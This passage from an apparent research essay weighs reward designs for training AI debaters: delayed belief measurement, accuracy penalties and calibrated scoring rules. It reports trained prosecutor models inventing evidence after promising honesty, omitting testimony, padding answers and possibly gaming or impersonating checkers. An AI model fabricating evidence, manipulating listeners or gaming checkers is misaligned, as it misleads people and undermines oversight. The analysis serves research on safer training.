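This doesn't show whether delay would improve the reward. If every effect faded to 40% of its original size, the delayed reward would be smaller for every argument, but the arguments would keep the same ranking. Delay helps only if the effects of bad arguments fade faster than those of good ones. The table gives a made-up example, in points out of 100.

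| Argument | Immediate shift | Share left after a month | Delayed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of the evidence | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Emotional pressure | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Convincing invented study | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Here, measuring beliefs later gives honesty a higher reward than pressure, but the invented study still gets the highest reward. The GPT-4o figures cover its conversations as a whole, so they don't show whether the effects of its sound arguments lasted longer than those of its misleading ones. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to hear real or invented evidence and compare how much of each effect remains after a month. They would have to correct the false evidence afterward.

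A belief can last or fade for reasons unrelated to its truth. Few people look up a study they heard about in a debate, so a judge may never discover that the study doesn't exist. An accurate belief can fade because the judge forgets the details that supported it. The debater's reward can also depend partly on the judge's friends. If most of Ruth's friends own restaurants, she'll hear objections to the minimum wage all month.

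Persistence is more meaningful for the promise claim, which has no answer to discover. A view that someone still holds after a month is probably closer to their considered opinion than one they reported a minute after the debate, though they may not have thought about the question since.

### Correcting the record before measuring

A developer could correct the debaters' false claims and then measure belief, instead of waiting for judges to come across the truth. The conspiracy study suggests that this can work. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief had risen by 13.6 points, and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving it about 6 points below where it started. In the second study, with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief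 ended about 3 points below where it started.

A reward measured after such corrections would have penalized the persuader. Promoting the theory could still bring a positive reward on average if corrections were rare enough. With a gain of 13.6 points when nobody corrects the claims and a loss of 5.8 when somebody does, the average reward would be zero if 70% of judges received a correction, or 79% with the second study's figures. An opposing debater would probably have to expose falsehoods even more often to have the same deterrent effect, because these participants heard from the researchers themselves that the AI had misled them.

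Only participants who had heard the case for the theory received a correction, so the study can't show whether accurate beliefs would have survived an equally forceful rebuttal. This matters for contested propositions, where nobody knows which side needs correcting. If a fresh opponent rebuts only one debater, the other side gets the last word and an unfair advantage.

In a fairer version, a corrector would fix both debaters' factual errors, and the judge would then report their belief again. In the minimum-wage debate, the corrector could remove the invented study of town C and describe what the town B researchers actually concluded. The debaters would then gain nothing from errors the corrector caught. Correction would help less with the promise claim, which depends less on facts.

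### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer field experiment, in which 3,160 registered voters received a chatbot for eight weeks of everyday use. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

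The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, so this result doesn't show that persuasion fades. The hidden persuasion was weak largely because there was little of it. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, and when the chatbot raised basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

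A side experiment on the same platform did measure whether attitude changes lasted. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

A judge in debate training, like someone in the open conversation, has agreed to listen to arguments on one subject. Belief shifts measured in judges could therefore greatly overstate how much the trained model would influence people who ask it for recipes and travel plans. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't make the training reward more accurate.

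### What waiting costs

A delayed reward is weaker and noisier. If 40% of each effect remains and people's ratings vary as much as before, a developer needs 6.25 times as many debates (1/0.4²) to detect the same difference between two strategies. Some judges will also drop out. About a fifth of the participants in the field experiment didn't complete the final survey, and with a similar loss the developer would need nearly eight times as many debates. The judges who drop out may differ from those who stay.

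The wait is a bigger obstacle. Wei and colleagues trained their courtroom prosecutors for 100 steps, and each step depended on the rewards from the one before. With a month's delay at every step, training would take more than eight years. A developer could shorten the delay to a day, which would give judges time to calm down and think but little time to encounter other evidence.

Another option is to collect delayed ratings once and train a reward model to predict them. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough conversations to fit a model of immediate attitude change, so a similar model of lasting change seems feasible. But the reward model would be another judge that stays fixed while the debaters keep training, and researchers would have to wait a month to check its latest predictions.

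Delayed measurement is more practical as a check on training than as the reward. The developer could train on immediate belief shifts and measure the beliefs of a sample of judges again a month later. If the immediate shift rose from 5 points to 10 while the lasting shift stayed at 2, the debaters would probably be learning to change beliefs in ways that don't last. If both rose together, the debaters might be learning to make better arguments or to tell lies that judges believe for longer.

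## Penalties for inaccuracy

A delayed reward still benefits a debater whose lies judges believe a month later. A more direct safeguard is to check debaters' statements and reduce their reward for each violation, such as a false claim. When Wei and colleagues penalized their courtroom prosecutors this way, the prosecutors used fewer than half as many misaligned strategies. The safeguard is weaker on contested propositions, where there is often no settled answer to check against and a debater can mislead without saying anything false.

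### The price of a falsehood

The penalized reward is

r = (b₁ − b₀) − λV

where V is the number of violations a checker detects and λ is the weight on each one. The weight works as a price. If λ is 0.3, a detected violation costs the debater as much as losing 30 points of the judge's belief, so it pays only if it gains more than 30 points.

Checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and each claim moves the judge 0.3 points, as in the earlier example with 25 claims. A false claim lowers the debater's expected reward once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 0.4 points (0.3/0.8), and a true claim does so once λ exceeds 6 points (0.3/0.05). With any weight between these, the debater does best by dropping its false claims and keeping its true ones.

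Some falsehoods gain the debater much more than others, though. To deter an invented study that moves the judge 10 points, the weight has to exceed 12.5 points. At that weight, false alarms take away about 0.6 points per true claim, twice what the claim earns, so the debater would do better to stop citing ordinary facts. A single weight can deter large lies without also discouraging ordinary true claims only if the checker rarely flags a true claim, in this example less than 2.4% of the time.

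The right weight also depends on how far judges move. Wei and colleagues used a weight of 0.3 with a juror whose belief could rise by 90 points. People in the largest persuasion experiments moved about 10 points in a whole conversation, so with them the same penalty would far outweigh the persuasion. But the weight would be too low for the most easily moved judges. In the earlier example, pressure moved them 50 points and an honest case moved them 10, so a debater who applied pressure would gain 40 more points and lose only 30 to the penalty.

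A penalty for inaccuracy corrects one weakness of a zero-sum reward, under which two debaters who invent equally convincing studies lose nothing. The penalty lowers each debater's reward for anything it invents, whatever the other debater does.

### Instructions and clean examples

Before changing the reward, Wei and colleagues tried to reduce the prosecutors' use of forbidden strategies by giving them a detailed prompt that defined the 11 forbidden strategies and 31 permitted ones. They also trained some models to imitate 614 transcripts in which an auditing model had found no forbidden strategy. The transcripts came either from the prosecutor's own model or from a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial before any training on belief shift.

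| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own clean transcripts | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The researchers then trained all these models on belief shift for 100 steps, and most of the improvement disappeared. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others.

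A prosecutor could restate the rules and still break them. In an assault case from 1849, one wrote in its reasoning that it would make "no false claims or misrepresentation," then presented a threatening letter, supposedly preserved in the victim's archives, that wasn't on the evidence list. The prompt and the examples had changed how the models argued at the start, but training still rewarded them for inventing evidence.

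### What the penalty changed

Wei and colleagues next subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of the 11 misaligned strategies that the auditor found in a trial. They kept the detailed prompt and trained for 200 steps. In each cell, the first figure is for the 4-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Preparation | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
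| Prompt only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than they did without a penalty. Without one, 100 steps of training with the basic prompt had raised the belief shift by about 76% and 132%. Wei and colleagues think the models explored too few effective honest strategies. That would explain why examples from a stronger model helped, while the models' own clean transcripts made little difference by the end. With the stronger model's examples, the small prosecutors reached a balance of persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

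The use of coercive strategies, such as dictating what the juror should believe, fell more than the use of distortive ones, such as inventing evidence. A prosecutor can drop a phrase like "you must now be 90% sure" and keep the rest of its argument, but it may have nothing to replace an invented confession. Models also fail to detect some of their own inventions, which may make those inventions harder to unlearn.

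The same Qwen model played the juror, detected violations during training and measured the final results, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to violations that it misses. The doctoral students who checked its work mostly agreed with it, and the transcripts they reviewed included some from penalized prosecutors, though only from halfway through training. The pattern was similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

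### Recognizing a fabrication without avoiding it

If models fabricate partly because they can't tell that their evidence is invented, teaching them to spot invented evidence might help. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors simultaneously on belief shift and on labeling evidence as real or invented. Some invented items were made by changing one detail of a real item, so the models couldn't rely on length or style.

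The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as prosecutors without this extra training. The penalty, by contrast, improved the prosecutors' conduct without making them much better at spotting fabrications.

This makes sense if the reward determines how the debater behaves. A prosecutor that knows a confession is invented but still earns reward by citing it has no reason to stop. If it got better at detecting falsehoods, it might even start to make knowingly the false claims it used to make by mistake. A penalty applies whether or not the debater knows its claim is false, so it can discourage a model from citing the invented study of town C even if the model believes the study exists.

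### Why the second fabrication is free

The penalty that Wei and colleagues used fails to account for how often a prosecutor used a strategy. For each trial, the auditor labeled each strategy 1 if the prosecutor had used it at all and 0 if not. A prosecutor who invented one witness and a prosecutor who invented six both received a 1 for false information and lost 0.3.

Suppose each fabrication moves the juror 10 points and the auditor always notices.

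| Fabrications | Gain in belief | Penalty with a yes-or-no label | Net | Net if each one costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | −10 | −40 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | +10 | −80 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | +30 | −120 |

With the label, the first fabrication loses 20 points and each later one gains 10. The prosecutor therefore scores best by inventing either nothing or as much as possible.

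The training algorithm, GRPO, can make this worse. If every attempt in a group contains a fabrication, the penalty is the same for each and cancels out. The algorithm then reinforces whichever attempt changed the juror's attitude most. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a similar problem in question answering. If a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score −1, GRPO does not reinforce the honest one over the wrong one.

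The auditor already listed the invented facts in each trial, so charging for every one would have been a small change.

### Penalizing the number or the share

A developer could penalize a debater for each false claim or for the share of its claims that are false. Suppose a debater arguing for a higher minimum wage has already made 18 true claims and 7 false ones. The table shows how one more claim would change each penalty.

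| Penalty based on | One more false claim | One more true claim |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no label | 0 | 0 |
| The number of false claims | +λ | 0 |
| The share of false claims | +0.028λ | −0.011λ |

A fixed penalty per false claim treats every falsehood equally, but false alarms add up as a debater makes more claims. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a debater who makes 25 true claims is penalized for 1.25 of them on average.

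When the penalty is based on the share of claims that are false, each additional false claim adds less to it. With 18 true claims, the first false claim adds 0.053λ, nearly twice as much as the eighth. A debater with seven false claims could also reduce the penalty by adding ten true but irrelevant facts about the history of wages, which would lower the false share from 28% to 20%.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that a model rewarded for accuracy can pad its answers with less relevant facts. The reward was the share of the model's claims that were correct, and training raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7%. But a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration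 attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4% with little loss of accuracy. In a debate, padding might also persuade listeners, since they respond to the number of claims.

An all-or-nothing reward can still work well if nothing else in training rewards falsehoods. After the first falsehood in a reply, further ones carry no extra penalty, but the model gains nothing by adding them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reply a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for a graded score.

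A debate developer could copy this by rewarding belief shift only when the checker finds no violation. Debates with a violation would have to score lower than the worst honest result. If they scored zero, a debater could escape a negative reward by making something up when the judge was moving away from its side. This method also needs some debates without violations to reward, which is another reason to begin with clean examples.

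All these figures warrant some caution. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods for improving accuracy and found that none clearly outperformed the untrained model. The rewards had instead encouraged particular formats, lengths or very short answers. They tested the relevance-based method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, with a tenth of its original training, but did not test the all-or-nothing reward.

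### Telling a persuader to be accurate

Telling a model to be accurate can have a large effect without any training. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for a conspiracy theory or against it. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against the theories were about as effective as they were without the instruction (11.0 points compared with 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance).

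Part of the drop came from GPT-4o not promoting the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it was still 64% as persuasive as without the instruction, mostly by using true but misleading facts. This implies a rise in belief of about 7.6 points.

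Training on belief shift would probably undo some of this effect, because a debater that changed sides partway through would receive a negative reward and learn not to. The courtroom results also suggest that the instruction would lose its effect without a penalty. But the true side still had some advantage when GPT-4o argued as instructed, with the case against the theories about 3 points stronger than the case for them. Debaters required to make only accurate claims would therefore do somewhat better, on average, when defending the truth.

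### Penalizing what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai and colleagues penalized the effect on the listener instead of the statements. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the house seller, rewarding it for keeping belief misalignment low. After training, misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of the model, a reduction of 77.6%. The trained seller also had a lower task score, 0.40 instead of 0.53, although scores varied widely between conversations. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations took fewer resources. It reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but left the task score almost unchanged, at 0.52.

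In the minimum-wage debate, a developer could ask the judge factual questions before and after the debate, such as whether the increase in town B slowed job growth. If a debater says that employment in town B grew, a checker would pass the statement because it is true. But the judge's answer would move away from the truth, so the debater would lose reward. A debater that never mentioned town B might avoid the penalty, because the judge's answer wouldn't change.

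This method requires someone to decide which facts belong on a list. That would be harder for the minimum wage, which has a large body of research, than for the houses in the experiment, which have five features each.

### True evidence for one side

A prosecutor model penalized for inaccuracy can still persuade a juror without lying. When Wei and colleagues reran the trial over the sailor's stolen clothes with a penalized prosecutor, it kept to the evidence list instead of inventing a confession, and the juror's belief in the two defendants' guilt still reached 0.82 after two rounds.

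In those rounds, the prosecutor never mentioned that the wife of one of the accused had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. It received no penalty for this, because omission isn't among the 42 strategies that the auditor looked for. The list also permits framing, time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear. The debater that appealed to Ruth's worry about her staff might have received no penalty.

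Adding omission to the list would help only if the checker could detect it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could detect when a headline and picture misled readers by leaving out context from the article. The models often failed to detect this even when given the article. Special training brought a small model up to the level of one about 30 times larger, so checkers can improve. In that test, however, the full article set the standard for what a reader should know. A debate about the minimum wage has no such standard, and a debater with an assigned side can't be expected to present both sides. Having an opponent describe town B is probably a better remedy than penalizing the debater for leaving it out.

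### Claims that experts dispute

Suppose a debater says that a large increase in the minimum wage would cost jobs, a claim on which economists disagree. The checker should recognize that the evidence conflicts, but language models tend to call such claims supported or refuted. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four models on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could choose that label and had instructions for when to use it, but they still called between 21% and 48% of the claims supported or refuted.

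One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models had both pieces of evidence and classified the claim as refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. Xu didn't independently confirm the dataset's labels, so the error rates are only as reliable as those labels.

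The developer's instructions can also settle a dispute. The prompt for *ClaimCheck* (2025), an automated fact-checking system, reserves the "conflicting" label for claims on which reputable sources contradict each other irreconcilably, and it counts a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. The second rule is useful against the invented study of town C, but it would also penalize a true claim whose source the checker couldn't find.

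Automated fact-checkers often have difficulty finding sources. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims. The best system correctly labeled 70% of the claims in a set of expert-written scientific claims, but no system exceeded 45% on one set of real-world climate claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the researchers supplied the right evidence instead of letting the systems search for it. A penalty should therefore be more reliable for the mask claim than for most political arguments.

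If the checker wrongly treats the claim about lost jobs as false, the debater opposing the minimum wage increase is penalized every time it makes the claim, while its opponent can deny it without penalty. Over thousands of debates, the model would learn the checker's position on the minimum wage, even though part of the appeal of a belief-shift reward was that the developer didn't have to take a position. A safer rule would penalize a debater for a disputed claim only when it presents the claim as settled.

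Professional fact-checkers could review the hardest cases. They seem to agree well when they check the same claim. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared two American organizations and found one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after some adjustments. But *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both of the organizations it studied. Reviewers who sample from a debate would also have to choose which claims to check, and one side may make more claims of the kind they choose.

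### A second judge to exploit

Training with an accuracy penalty rewards a debater for changing the judge's belief and penalizes it for claims the checker marks as inaccurate, so the debater can learn to exploit the weaknesses of both the judge and the checker.

The courtroom auditor's instructions show where such weaknesses might be. To avoid false alarms, the auditor was to count only specific invented facts, such as a named person, a document or a number. Statements about what was missing didn't count, nor did doubtful cases. Under that rule, a debater could probably say "no study has found any job losses" without penalty, even if the town B study was in its notes.

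A debater could also hide a false figure in a vague phrase, or attribute it to a source that the checker can't open. It might even try to impersonate the checker, as Alice impersonated the judge in the mathematics experiment. A developer should therefore evaluate debaters with a second checker that isn't used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one version of their checking system for the reward and another for the final evaluation. If violations fall according to the first checker but not the second, the debaters are learning to satisfy the first checker. People should also audit some of the transcripts, since two similar models may overlook the same violations.

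### Premises with nothing to check

Fact-checkers generally leave out opinions and predictions because nobody can prove or disprove them, according to an article from the Reynolds Journalism Institute (RJI). A debater can therefore avoid accuracy penalties by replacing factual claims with predictions. "The last increase eliminated 50,000 jobs" is checkable, but "the next increase will eliminate 50,000 jobs" isn't. Even an honest debater has a reason to prefer the second, since any checkable claim might be wrongly marked false.

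Most of the promise claim can't be fact-checked. A checker can catch a misstatement of the law, but it can't settle whether loyalty matters more than obeying it. If the penalty applies only to facts, training will favor debaters that rely less on facts and more on appeals to loyalty, whether or not those appeals are fair.

With a good checker and a suitable weight, a penalty can make the factual premises of a debate much more reliable. A judge of the minimum-wage claim would hear about real studies, with their results reported correctly. The debaters would still choose which studies to describe and how much importance to give to higher pay or lost jobs. Once both stop making false claims, the penalty is zero for each, and training can raise their reward only by increasing the belief shift.

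## Rewarding calibrated uncertainty instead of conversion

A penalty for false claims doesn't change the debater's goal, which is to change the judge's attitude as much as possible. A developer could instead reward the debater for leaving the judge with the right amount of confidence. This works well in theory, and has worked in related experiments, when someone eventually learns the answer. Contested propositions have no answer to learn, so the developer needs a substitute for it.

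### Why honesty gets the best score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer scores worse on average. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better. If a forecaster gives a claim probability q, the loss is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

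Suppose the forecaster really believes the probability is p. The expected loss from stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so honesty is the best policy.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules aren't proper. For example, a rule might score forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely would then expect to score 0.58 by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

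The logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is proper but does not limit losses. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, warns that under such rules one terrible prediction can outweigh all the others. Greenberg, who was designing an app to teach people to judge their own certainty, found that users expect a 50% forecast to earn zero points because it conveys no information.

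### Rewarding the judge's improvement

Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule to reward judges. A developer could also use one to reward debaters, by paying them for the improvement in the judge's score:

(b₀ − y)² − (b₁ − y)²

As before, b₀ and b₁ are the judge's beliefs before and after the debate. Suppose a debater argues that a planned minimum-wage increase will reduce restaurant employment within a year. The judge starts at b₀ = 0.5, and the evidence warrants 0.7, meaning about 70% of claims with similar evidence turn out to be true.

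| Judge's final belief | Belief-shift reward | Loss if true | Loss if false | Expected loss | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (debater says nothing) | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 | +0.0400 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 | −0.0225 |

If the judge starts at 0.5 and the calibrated belief is 0.7, the belief-shift reward is more than twice as large for moving the judge to 0.95 as for moving the judge to 0.7. The improvement reward is negative at 0.95, because the judge ends up further from 0.7 than if the debater had said nothing. It is zero at 0.9, which is as far above 0.7 as 0.5 is below it.

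The improvement reward also discourages debaters from creating unwarranted doubt. If the evidence for the mask claim warrants a probability of 0.95 and a debater lowers the judge's probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the debater loses 0.18 on average. A belief-shift reward would have given 0.30 to a debater arguing against the claim.

These are averages. In the 70% of cases where the employment claim turns out to be true, the debater would have earned more by overpersuading the judge. The much larger loss in the other 30% makes overpersuasion a bad strategy, so training needs many claims with known outcomes.

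If both debaters were rewarded for the judge's total improvement, neither would have a special reason to correct the other. Instead, the judge could state a belief after every turn, and each debater could be rewarded for the improvement from their own turns. If Alice takes the judge from 0.5 to 0.95, she loses 0.0225 on average. If Bob then brings the judge back to 0.7, he earns 0.0625. The two rewards add up to 0.04, the total improvement. Assigned sides no longer make much sense under this scheme, because a debater assigned to the weaker side would do best to concede.

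In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, this reward would have been positive for debaters and negative for lone advisors on average, because the average Brier loss of the judges' confidence fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

Like the belief-shift reward, the improvement reward is the same for an invented study as for an equally convincing real one, so the developer would still need an accuracy penalty. The debater might also have to exaggerate. If a skeptical judge starts at 50% and moves only halfway toward whatever probability the debater recommends, the debater would have to claim to be 90% sure to bring the judge to 70%.

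### Training on a reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this reward in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), training a model to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. They defined a model as calibrated if its readers' forecasts are calibrated, whatever words the model uses to convey its confidence.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

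1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model combined these into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary would give that answer with about 90% confidence. The researchers then trained the small model to imitate such summaries.
2. The model wrote a new paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer a related trivia question, giving a probability for each possible answer. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

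For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model to include the correct answer, with no reward for conveying uncertainty. They then tested both models with human readers, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. Readers of the two models were about equally accurate (60.1% and 59.6%), but their calibration error, the average gap between how confident they were and how often they were right, was 0.116 with the first model and 0.404 (about 40 percentage points) with the second.

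The benefit carried over to people even though a simulated reader had provided the training reward, which is encouraging for developers who can't afford human judges. However, these paragraphs were easy to read because many gave explicit percentages. A debate judge has their own opinions and hears from two sides, so their final belief depends on much more than a stated percentage.

Confidence is harder to interpret in words than in percentages, since "fairly sure" might mean 60% to one judge and 85% to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities that different readers might perceive.

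*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a similar reward for a model that predicts which image people will prefer. Half of the reward for content depends on whether the model chooses correctly. The rest depends on a separate "listener" model, which reads the first model's reasoning without its final answer and assigns a probability to the correct image. The first model earns the amount by which this probability exceeds 0.5. Training with this reward made the model more accurate, including on unfamiliar data.

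But the listener's part of the reward isn't proper. If the model's reasoning justifies only 70% confidence, bringing the listener to 0.7 earns 0.14 on average (0.7 × 0.2), while bringing it to 0.95 earns 0.315 (0.7 × 0.45). The formula rewards overpersuasion even though it uses the correct answer. Using it for debates would bring back much of the problem the improvement reward is meant to solve.

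People also don't seem to make better decisions when an AI explains its predictions more persuasively. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 19 of 80 people who read extremely persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI. The share was higher among people who read neutral explanations or none, though this comparison was exploratory.

### Training on the model's own confidence

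Most later work involves no reader and rewards a model for accurately estimating how likely its own answer is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a question, give an answer and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

A model might try to exploit this reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, which would bring the Brier loss down to zero. Damani and colleagues proved that this strategy doesn't maximize the reward. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be correct and report its confidence honestly.

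With the logarithmic rule, a model can sometimes earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. That earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The honest answer earns more only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also uses a logarithmic reward, but applies it to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can no longer choose a worse one.

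Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. In a similar experiment in mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

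Researchers have since developed several variations. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to different confidence statements. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates the judge instead, and uses the judge's probability that an answer is correct as the training reward. With 100 labeled examples, the judge's calibration error on individual reasoning steps fell from 0.073 to 0.011. But calibration doesn't give a judge information it lacks, so a judge that reads a program without running it can still miss that the program fails in a rare case.

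A developer could score the debater's stated confidence as well as the judge's belief. A debater facing a skeptical judge would then lose points for saying 90% when it believed 70%. But both scores require a known outcome.

### Calibrated and useless

A debater that avoids overpersuasion may also learn to commit to nothing. It could answer every question with "experts disagree" and leave the judge at 50%. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this, because a judge who assigns 50% to each of 100 claims is perfectly calibrated if 50 of them are true.

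| Judge's forecasts | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 10% for the others, of which 5 are true | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% for the same two groups | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell true claims from false ones. The judge who uses 100% and 0% is overconfident but much more useful. A reward based on calibration error would still give the debater more for producing the first judge. With the Brier score, the debater earns nothing for leaving a judge at 50% and a lot for helping the judge separate true claims from false ones.

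Band and colleagues checked for this problem by plotting readers' confidence against their accuracy, and found that confidence varied widely and mostly matched accuracy. But when the models wrote biographies, those that expressed confidence made more accurate claims than the one trained for factual accuracy, and the researchers attribute this partly to vagueness, a different kind of hedging. "She made important contributions to physics" is more likely to be true than a statement of what she discovered, but it tells the reader less. To discourage vagueness, the developer would have to choose the questions for scoring the judge and make them specific.

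### Claims that someone can settle

Without an outcome, the formula has no value for y. The simplest substitute is to score the judge on parts of the dispute that have answers. For the minimum-wage claim, the judge could forecast restaurant employment a year after the increase, or whether a study now underway will find job losses.

The developer doesn't have to check every forecast. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that honesty remains the best strategy even if the chance of a check is small. If the developer scores one forecast in ten at random, every strategy's expected reward shrinks to a tenth, so their ranking stays the same.

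The chance that a prediction is checked must not depend on the answer. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who estimates a company's risk of bankruptcy and won't be paid if it goes bankrupt. The adviser does best by saying the risk is zero. Publication bias could cause a milder version of this problem in debate training. Suppose researchers publish every study that finds job losses but only half of those that don't. If the true probability of finding losses is 0.7, then 82% of the published studies will find them (0.7 / 0.85), so the debater would do best by bringing the judge to 0.82.

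Some factual questions never get an answer. After a minimum-wage increase, nobody can observe what employment would have been without it. If the reward covers only forecasts, the debater also has no reason to help the judge weigh higher pay against lost jobs, or to avoid manipulating the judge's decision.

### Habits learned on answerable questions

A developer could train debaters only on questions with answers and hope that they still behave well on contested ones. Training would then never reward a debater for changing someone's opinion on the promise claim, so it would not directly encourage manipulation there.

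Calibration partly carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers and 0.40 before training. That was still seven times its error on the kind of question it had trained on. Band and colleagues trained a model on trivia, and a simulated reader's calibration error rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.342 on biomedical questions. A developer would have needed an answer key to notice either decline.

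All these test questions had correct answers. A model might learn to be careful about facts and still be overconfident about how to weigh jobs against wages, since its training never tested that. It might also recognize contested questions as a different kind of task, much as the chatbot therapist in the study by Williams and colleagues learned to treat some users differently.

### Experts who will know more

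Another option is to score the judge against what better-informed people believe later. If an expert panel gives the claim about job losses a probability of 0.8, the developer can use 0.8 in place of y.

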